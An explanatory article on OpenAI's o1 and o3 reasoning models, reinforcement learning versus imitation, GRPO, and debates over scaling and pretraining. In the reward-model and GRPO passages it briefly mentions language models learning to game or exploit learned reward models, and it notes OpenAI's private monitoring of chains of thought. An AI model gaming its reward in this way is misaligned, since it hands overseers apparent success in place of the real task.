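# OpenAI's reasoning models and the debate over imitation versus reinforcement learning

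## How o1 was trained, and how that differs from imitating text

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before it answers a question. OpenAI released a preview of it on 12 September 2024 and published its results the same day in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the kinds that score well become more likely. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field each year, observed that nearly every other major laboratory had built them by the end of 2025. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and deprecated o1.

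Before o1, developers had improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more human writing. o1 suggested another way to improve them, and many people drew the broader conclusion that imitating human data is not enough and that learning from reward now matters most. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what each kind of training does to a model.

### Learning to predict text

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Pretraining does this over a very large body of text, most of it human writing. At each position the training program looks up the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make that token a little likelier. The quantity to minimise is the average, over all positions t, of

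−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the actual token and p is the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty at that position is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. Every token of the text is a target, the commas as much as the decisive step of a proof. The model at the end of this stage is the base model.

Developers can then train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with solutions written by experts. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it typically uses the same penalty as pretraining. Both are forms of imitation, because the model scores well by matching text that already exists.

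### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt y at a question, and a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward R(y). Training maximises the expected reward, E[R(y)], over the model's own attempts, rather than their match to a supplied text. For questions with right answers, Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes sampling several attempts, adjusting the weights to favour the correct ones, and repeating the process on the same questions.

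Reinforcement learning and pretraining use similar arithmetic, despite this difference in aims. Lambert explains in the lectures that accompany the book that, in reinforcement learning, the program computes the change in weights that would make each token of an attempt more likely, then scales that change by how good the attempt was. Pretraining computes the same kind of change for tokens that people wrote, and counts every token equally.

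Reward therefore provides little information per token. An attempt of ten thousand tokens may receive a single score, which applies to useful and useless tokens alike. But the model can learn from reasoning that nobody has written down, including the false starts and second checks that published solutions usually leave out. It does need some skill to begin with, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good attempt.

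OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to language models well before o1. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the company's GPT-3 model on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that scored highly with the reward model. Raters preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

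The reward in that work represented what raters liked, which is not the same as being right. A month before o1 appeared, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called such a reward model "just a vibe check". He said that a language model soon learns to game it, so the training cannot run for long. He added that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated full reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain, and he thought this was because it is hard to find an objective reward for tasks like summarising an article or telling a joke.

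For some tasks, an automatic check can easily supply an objective reward, called a verifiable reward. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it is not. For code, the check runs the model's program against a set of tests. Researchers had trained models on such rewards since 2022, but Lambert says their methods either did not scale as far as later ones or reduced the model's general ability. He considers o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the first successful deployments of the approach.

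### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught o1 to think productively in its chain of thought. Users had been prompting ordinary models to produce chains of thought since 2022 by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to a question. With o1, OpenAI used training to improve the chain itself. According to the company, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change its approach when the current one was failing. The company also reported that accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question.

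OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training questions, the source of the reward or the amount of computing power, so an engineer could not have repeated the work from what it did publish. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), an academic test of o1-preview from the month after the launch, had only the launch post as a source for its description of the method. Even the widely shared claim that o1 learned from verifiable rewards is an inference from the kinds of problems on which it improved.

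OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought. Users saw a summary, and developers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read. The company said it wanted to monitor an unedited chain of thought without showing it to users, and also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) took competitive advantage to mean keeping other developers from training their own models on o1's reasoning. If he was right, OpenAI thought other developers could benefit from imitating reasoning that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning.

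Little information was available, so early reconstructions of o1 were wrong or remain unconfirmed. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an analysis published in the newsletter Interconnects the week o1 launched, proposed that a reward model had scored each step of the reasoning during training. It also proposed that the released system generated several candidates for each step and rated them while working through a problem, although an OpenAI representative had described o1 as a model and "not a system".

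### The results at launch

OpenAI gave most prominence to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad with 15 problems and whole-number answers. It compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of the time. The post's table has these scores:

| Model | Accuracy with one attempt | Accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts |
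|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The text of the post gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, and does not explain the difference. o1 scored 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 of its attempts at each problem.

These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum setting for thinking time, while GPT-4o had no comparable hidden working, so the models differed in both training and length of thought. The voting column partly addresses this by showing that repetition alone does not close the gap. GPT-4o gained four points from 64 attempts, which used about 64 times the computing power. The post has no figures for how o1 would have scored if it had to answer at GPT-4o's length.

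The research group Epoch AI later tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer thinking. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses a gain in score as the increase in pretraining compute needed to match it, which it estimates at roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on several science and mathematics tests. To separate the two sources, the group used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and found a roughly even split. This split is fragile because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Also, even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain the group credits to training may come from longer thinking.

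The improvement varied by task. OpenAI had human trainers compare anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to hard, open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news digest on the launch, reports that personal writing was one task where GPT-4o did better. Training on verifiable rewards would produce this pattern, since no program can check whether a letter is well written.

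### An open method: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Four months later, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the clearest public account of how such training can work. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. OpenAI may have trained o1 quite differently, but R1-Zero shows what a simple version of the idea can achieve.

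The team collected questions with checkable answers, among them 26,000 mathematics problems that ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. They left out proofs, because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for keeping its working inside prescribed markers. It then computed an "advantage" for each attempt i:

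Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, ignoring the formatting reward. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. When all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A correct attempt has a stronger effect on the update when it is rarer in its group. One correct attempt among 16 would have an advantage of +3.87.

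This algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the model, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference copy, which the DeepSeek team updated every 400 steps. The method Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT relies on an additional network, often about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. Such predictions are hard to make when the model may contradict itself later in the attempt. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The team also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

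Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which the team prices at $202,000. Accuracy on AIME 2024 with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final single-attempt accuracy as 71.0%, a figure from the paper's first version. This is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, because the starting model is known and the same model was tested before and after training. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, since the exam took place before the base model's data ended in July 2024 and the team's filter could miss paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date.

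The result doesn't separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, because attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" in the working and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after step 8,000. Performance and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Some of the growth in length may also come from the training algorithm, GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect answers progressively longer, and offers a corrected version.

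R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the team brought imitation back. They trained the model on a few thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning and on about 800,000 samples at a later stage. They also used those 800,000 samples to train smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero.

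R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only questions, reference answers and tests, with no worked solutions. But DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens with a large share of mathematics and code, so Guo and colleagues write that it had already seen a great deal of written reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated. The researchers say this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

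## What the o1 and o3 results show about scaling reinforcement learning

OpenAI's launch post for o1 plotted the effects of training and of longer thinking separately, unlike DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero. Its two charts plot single-attempt accuracy on the AIME against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by a fixed factor. In one chart, accuracy rises with RL compute, the computing power spent on reinforcement learning during training. In the other, it rises with test-time compute, the computing power the trained model spends on a question. The points in both charts lie close to a straight line.

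A developer pays for RL compute once per model, but for test-time compute on every question. OpenAI labeled the RL compute "train-time compute", which is easy to mistake for pretraining. The Obsolete Newsletter, for example, described the chart as showing the benefit of more pretraining, which neither chart shows.

OpenAI's o1 charts do not completely separate the effects of RL compute and test-time compute. Test-time compute helps o1 so much because reinforcement learning taught it to use a long chain of thought. OpenAI also did not say whether it held the length of the chain of thought fixed as RL compute increased. If o1's chains of thought grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the gain in the RL chart came from longer thinking.

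### Brown's case for thinking time

Before o1 existed, Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind it, argued for test-time compute, the computing power spent at the moment of decision. Its value was a main topic of Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from his time at Meta's AI research laboratory. During his doctorate, Brown had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit Texas hold'em poker. At the TED AI conference in October 2024, he said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

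In the same talk he asked whether developers were "really going to train models that cost hundreds of billions of dollars". He argued that each further gain from a larger training run multiplies the cost, until nobody will pay it. A model's thinking time on a single question costs little at first, so developers can increase it many times over before it also becomes too expensive.

Poker programs and the Go program AlphaGo Zero used search procedures designed for games, but language models had no equally effective general method. According to lecture slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, majority voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but stopped helping before 100 attempts. o1's long chain of thought let a language model use additional computing power more productively.

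Brown's ratio of 100,000 applies to poker, and nothing in the o1 charts supports a ratio of that size for language models. The Obsolete Newsletter also objected that readers could not tell what the best scores cost, because OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Those axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before, and o1-preview was already six times as expensive per token as GPT-4o. Long thinking times also slow down testing. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, evaluation became a bottleneck after OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad extended its models' thinking from seconds to hours.

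### o3 and a tenfold increase in training

OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In the release post, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining had in the GPT series. The company had increased both training compute and thinking time about tenfold again and still saw clear gains. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to larger-scale reinforcement learning.

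OpenAI increased both RL training compute and the amount of thinking at answer time, so o3's best scores reflect both. OpenAI also reported that o3 outperformed o1 at the same cost and response time, which is more informative because it shows that training had made the model better at using a given amount of thought. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of RL compute, since OpenAI did not identify o3's base model or describe any changes to its training problems and methods.

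OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter. When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, the model can search for utility data, write code to make a forecast, and search again if the first results are inadequate. o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with access to Python, though OpenAI warned against comparing this with scores obtained without tools.

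### From hand-designed selection to o3

Competitive programming is the clearest case of training replacing human engineering. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that it had trained further on programming and entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The contest has six problems, each split into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

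For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. OpenAI's selection procedure ran them on 256 test inputs, which the model had also generated, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every input. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the test results, and submitted the best programs, starting with the hardest subtask. The researchers had tuned this ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

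OpenAI used a much simpler rule to choose o3's submissions. The model made 1,024 attempts at each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that used the most test-time compute.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed selection | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
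| o3 | 50 | Most test-time compute | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. o1-ioi's candidates therefore included enough good programs for gold, but the selection procedure could not find them within 50 submissions. o3 did part of this checking in its chain of thought. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared their outputs. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning, without OpenAI's researchers programming it.

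OpenAI's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning "alone" could reach this level overstates the result, because o3 had 1,024 attempts per problem and people chose the rule for picking 50 of them. OpenAI also ran the test after the contest, with a version of o3 trained on newer data, although it checked that the olympiad problems were not in that data.

Developers of other models have continued to rely on selection methods designed by people. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold at the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b by grouping and ranking many candidate programs, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of the gains for one model. Its score rose from 130 to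 280 after supervised fine-tuning that included synthetic reasoning, to 291 after reinforcement learning, and to 468 after five rounds of refinement at test time. The gold threshold was 438.3. Reinforcement learning added 11 of the 338 points gained. It was applied after imitation had already produced the easier gains, so its share might have been different in another order, but a larger role for reinforcement learning is clearly not guaranteed.

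### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to work out from OpenAI's charts how much RL compute a given gain requires. He points out that a later version of the o1 charts has relative numbers on the horizontal axes, each of which covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

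A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. For test-time compute, b is about 30. For RL compute Ord takes it to be half that, about 15. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in test-time compute, or 100 times as much, but four in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. More generally, multiplying RL compute by some factor is worth about as much as multiplying thinking time by the square root of that factor. Ten times the RL compute is worth roughly three times the thinking.

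The figure of 10,000 is approximate. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, which implies a figure closer to 4,000. But Ord found similar behaviour in a chart from the o3 launch, where accuracy on another version of the exam rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. He also found that o3 matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts for ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, but this fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

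Poor returns were acceptable at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1. If the two already use 1 unit each, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord uses these two cases, and the same arithmetic gives the others in the table.

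| RL compute before the increase (pretraining = 1) | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By contrast, getting the same improvement by tripling the number of reasoning tokens would triple the cost of serving every user. So OpenAI had good reason to increase RL compute while it was cheap. Ord thought this period was nearly over. In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one or two further jumps from 10 or 100 times more RL compute, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

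Ord's most dramatic and least certain estimate is that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier research suggests that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Ord gets the RL figure by doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six. The estimate combines results from different models and tasks, including board games, and he calls it an educated guess.

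### Few bits, or the right ones

Ord attributes the weak returns to how little information reinforcement learning provides. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argues that a token of text can provide at most about 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 for most of it, since the model can already predict much of what comes next.

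An attempt that earns only a pass or a fail provides at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

where p is the model's chance of success. This is 1 bit when p is one half, and only 0.08 when p is one in a hundred. Spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, even a full bit comes to 0.0001 per token. On tasks that take a million tokens it is a hundred times less. Ord puts the overall disadvantage at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, for the same compute.

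He notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is worth more than the rest. Many tokens on the internet are of little use to anyone. The explanation has another gap, because if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, its line on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The line would be shallower only if efficiency fell as training continued. Longer attempts would have this effect, and R1-Zero's did grow longer, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the slope in OpenAI's charts.

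Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with how quickly reinforcement learning works. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he observes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. He adds that it works better than fine-tuning a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives a signal on every token.

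Since the text is the same in both cases, Millidge concludes that the training objective makes the difference. Imitation adjusts the model to match every word of an attempt, including words that don't affect the answer, and these adjustments outweigh the useful ones. A reward for success provides far less information, but all of it concerns the task. Millidge calls his account speculative and reports no new experiment.

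Millidge accepts Ord's count of bits, and his own account also implies a limit. Reinforcement learning can make a small, precise change to a strong model, but it cannot supply the vast amount of information needed to learn a language. This explains why the first, cheap rounds of training produced large gains, but it gives no reason to expect that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will be worth the cost once it makes up most of the training budget.

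Both writers also expect the gains to be concentrated in the tasks developers train on. Millidge has since put more weight on transfer to other tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion from September, he said that some generalisation from reinforcement learning was already visible in practice.

### The forecast against the results of 2026

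Ord based his forecast on training curves for only two OpenAI models, both tested on versions of one exam. Scores on that exam cannot exceed 100%, so any curve must flatten near the top, even if the model would keep improving on harder problems. A curve for one training run also cannot show the effect of better algorithms or training problems, which may produce the same gain with less compute. The laboratories have not published the totals that would show when reinforcement learning starts to cost more than pretraining.

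A later development makes thinking time more valuable than his estimates assumed. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) defines "compute extrapolation" as a model's ability to make good use of more thinking than it did in training. For example, a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per attempt during reinforcement learning might make good use of a million on a harder problem. Tillman measures this ability with a ceiling and a slope, both relative to a budget N. He chooses N so that 99% of training compute went to tasks using no more than N each, which keeps a few unusually long attempts from distorting the result. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra thinking stops helping. The slope is how fast performance rises beyond N compared with the earlier trend. A slope of 1 means that the trend continues unchanged, and 0 means that the gains stop.

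Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 had little or no such ability, and that laboratories began to master it only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to come more easily in mathematics and computer security, where a model can recognise partial progress. The ability allows training on shorter tasks to improve performance on much longer ones, a benefit that Ord's calculation leaves out. Without it, a developer has to pay for very long attempts in training before users can benefit from very long thinking. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect, because laboratories do not publish how much compute they use per task in training.

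OpenAI has since scaled test-time compute much further, as in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company announced that it had solved the Millennium Prize problem on these equations by proving that their solutions can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Patel (2026) reports in *Noam Brown* that the run used 10,000 AI agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens per agent. He compares the total to 4,000 years of full-time thought by one person.

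Credit for the mathematics is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024, with later additions) relays his concern that OpenAI might have trained on their sessions with its coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen their work ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science, September 2026).

Brown now works on multi-agent systems, which he describes as a way to spend test-time compute in parallel instead of waiting years for one agent to finish. Yet in the Chinese text of the interview published by 程 (2026), *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*, he gives the number of agents less than 10% of the credit for the proof. He says the main reason for the success was a general and very capable model. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single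 agent, and Brown says a full set of comparisons at that scale would cost too much. His figure also covers only the use of many agents, so it doesn't show how much the long thinking time contributed to the model's success.

The proof came sooner than Brown had expected. He had noticed that the mathematics problems AI could solve, measured by how long they take people, were getting about ten times harder each year, and had projected a Millennium Prize solution for around 2028, according to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*. Ord had allowed for another jump or two, so the proof does not refute him. But he had also suggested that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, which fits poorly with Brown's view that the model itself mattered most. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI trained that model, so they cannot tell whether its strength came from more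 RL compute, a better base model or better methods.

Brown sees a different possible limit, the supply of hard problems. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, always had an opponent of its own strength. A language model learns nothing from a problem it can solve in a second, just as R1-Zero learned nothing from questions on which every attempt succeeded. Brown says that as models improve, fewer of the available problems are hard enough to teach them anything. He does not think OpenAI has reached this limit, and he expects researchers to find ways around it.

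## What OpenAI's leaders have said about whether pretraining slowed

A better base model could be one reason the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is strong. But since late 2024, many people in the industry have said that pretraining has slowed. They may mean that prediction error no longer falls as expected when compute rises, that developers no longer raise pretraining compute as quickly, or that users notice less improvement from each increase. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

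### What a scaling law predicts

Expectations about prediction error come from a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of small training runs and use to forecast large ones. A common form is

error ≈ E + A × C^(−α)

where C is pretraining compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that depend on the training method and the data. As an illustration, let α be 0.05 and let the removable part of the error start at 1.00. Ten times more compute lowers it to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79 and a thousand times to 0.71. These three steps remove 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, and each costs ten times as much as the one before.

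A model can therefore match the scaling law's forecast and still disappoint its users. Developers may also stop raising pretraining compute while the law holds, because they are short of chips or because the same money brings larger gains elsewhere. Or a company could keep spending on pretraining after the error had stopped falling, and users might not notice if reinforcement learning was improving the product.

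### From "there is no wall" to GPT-4.5

On 14 November 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" on X. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) links the post to an article in the technology publication The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's next model was only moderately better than GPT-4 and a smaller leap than earlier models had been. Improvements can shrink in this way even if the scaling law still holds. Altman's post does not mention pretraining, and he could have defended it by pointing to reinforcement learning alone, since OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier.

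Three days earlier Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He later gave a reason at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to Bell's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, he said pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet and its data is not growing. This is a more serious claim than The Information's, because the forecast assumes a developer has enough fresh text to match the extra compute. If the text runs out, prediction error may no longer fall as forecast. But Sutskever did not think scaling in general was over. CFG quotes him as saying, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

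Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had taken the opposite view in July 2024, saying "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up". This can't be literally true of prediction error, since a law of the form above has diminishing returns from the start. Scott presumably meant that the returns were still worth the money.

All of them had a financial stake in the question. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion the month before Altman's post, and Microsoft was its main backer. A new company like Sutskever's stands to gain if the established method has reached its limits.

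Altman was more specific in Tokyo in February 2025, when he called pretraining the "old world". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning* presents this as part of a broad consensus that pretraining had hit a wall, but the remarks it quotes are mostly about efficiency. Altman said reasoning models brought "an incredible new compute efficiency gain", and that on many benchmarks OpenAI could get scores it would once have expected only from GPT-6, using "models that are much smaller". A company that can do this has good reason to move spending away from pretraining, even if pretraining works as well as before.

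Altman also said the new method did not make models better at everything, but "we can get it better in certain dimensions". He gave competitive programming as an example of fast progress, saying o1 had ranked around one-millionth in the world, o3 ranked 175th, and an internal model was around 50th. He said the same systems were "not so good" at inventing new algorithms, physics or biology, and expected that ability to come with another hundredfold increase in scale. OpenAI planned to combine reasoning with "a much bigger model", which meant more of the pretraining he had called the old world, and he thought the first signs of that ability might appear then.

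In *Three Observations*, an essay from the same month, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources, which is the concern Brown had raised about very large training runs. The rule also combines pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time, so it would hold even if one of the three had stalled and the others had made up for it.

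At the end of February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model that answered without o1's long chain of thought. It was the closest thing to a public test of more pretraining on its own, and many people found it underwhelming. It did not impress users as GPT-4 had. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), Jack Whitaker argued that GPT-4.5 had improved as much as the scaling law predicted, and that its critics had mistaken the logarithmic gains for a failure. He may be right, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI did not publish the model's prediction error alongside the forecast.

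Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, offered an explanation for why companies had paused in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* He wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning a fixed gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Reasoning was new enough in 2025 that its early gains took less compute than that. On McGrew's account, a developer should spend on reasoning until its returns fall to the level of pretraining's, then increase spending on both. Transformer also points to limited computing capacity, and the scaling law could still hold under either explanation.

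### OpenAI rebuilds its pretraining

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, made pretraining a competitive problem for OpenAI. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that the model was so good because Google had improved its pretraining, an area in which OpenAI had recently struggled. She added that many researchers considered better pretraining the key to models that generalise beyond the subjects they were trained on. Altman told his researchers to prepare for "rough vibes". Google's success suggests that the problem was how OpenAI did pretraining, since a general limit should have held back Google too.

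In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview published on 1 December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had been "specifically supercharging our pre-training efforts for the last half year". He and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had been "building that muscle of pre-training" and assembling a team around it. He thought OpenAI could now go "head-to-head with Gemini 3 easily on pre-training". His remark about building muscle implies that pretraining had received too little attention before mid-2025. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Chen also saw significant room for further improvement but gave no specifics.

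Chen was talking about effort and skill, and he gave no figures for pretraining compute. They would be hard to infer from OpenAI's total spending, because he said the company uses more compute on exploratory research than on training the models it releases.

Leaks from the same weeks point to engineering faults. The Information reported that Chen had told colleagues that a new model, codenamed Garlic, did well against Gemini 3 in coding and reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model* adds that Garlic included fixes for bugs found while pretraining another model, Shallotpeat. If this second-hand account is accurate, OpenAI had run into problems it could fix rather than a limit to what pretraining can achieve.

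### Did o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model?

Kourabi and Patel (2026) made a stronger claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains had come from "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone" (post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining). Their account is an outside estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed.

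OpenAI did not identify o3's base model. If this claim is right, o3 and o1 share the same base, so o3's improvement over o1 would have to come from later training and longer thinking. The claim would also mean that OpenAI had stopped raising pretraining compute for its main models while those models kept getting better.

But "alone" is too strong even by Kourabi and Patel's own account. They write that OpenAI gathers data from its various training programs and feeds it back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model usually learns by imitation, predicting the next token of selected material. Two models built on GPT-4o's base could therefore differ a good deal in what they had learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

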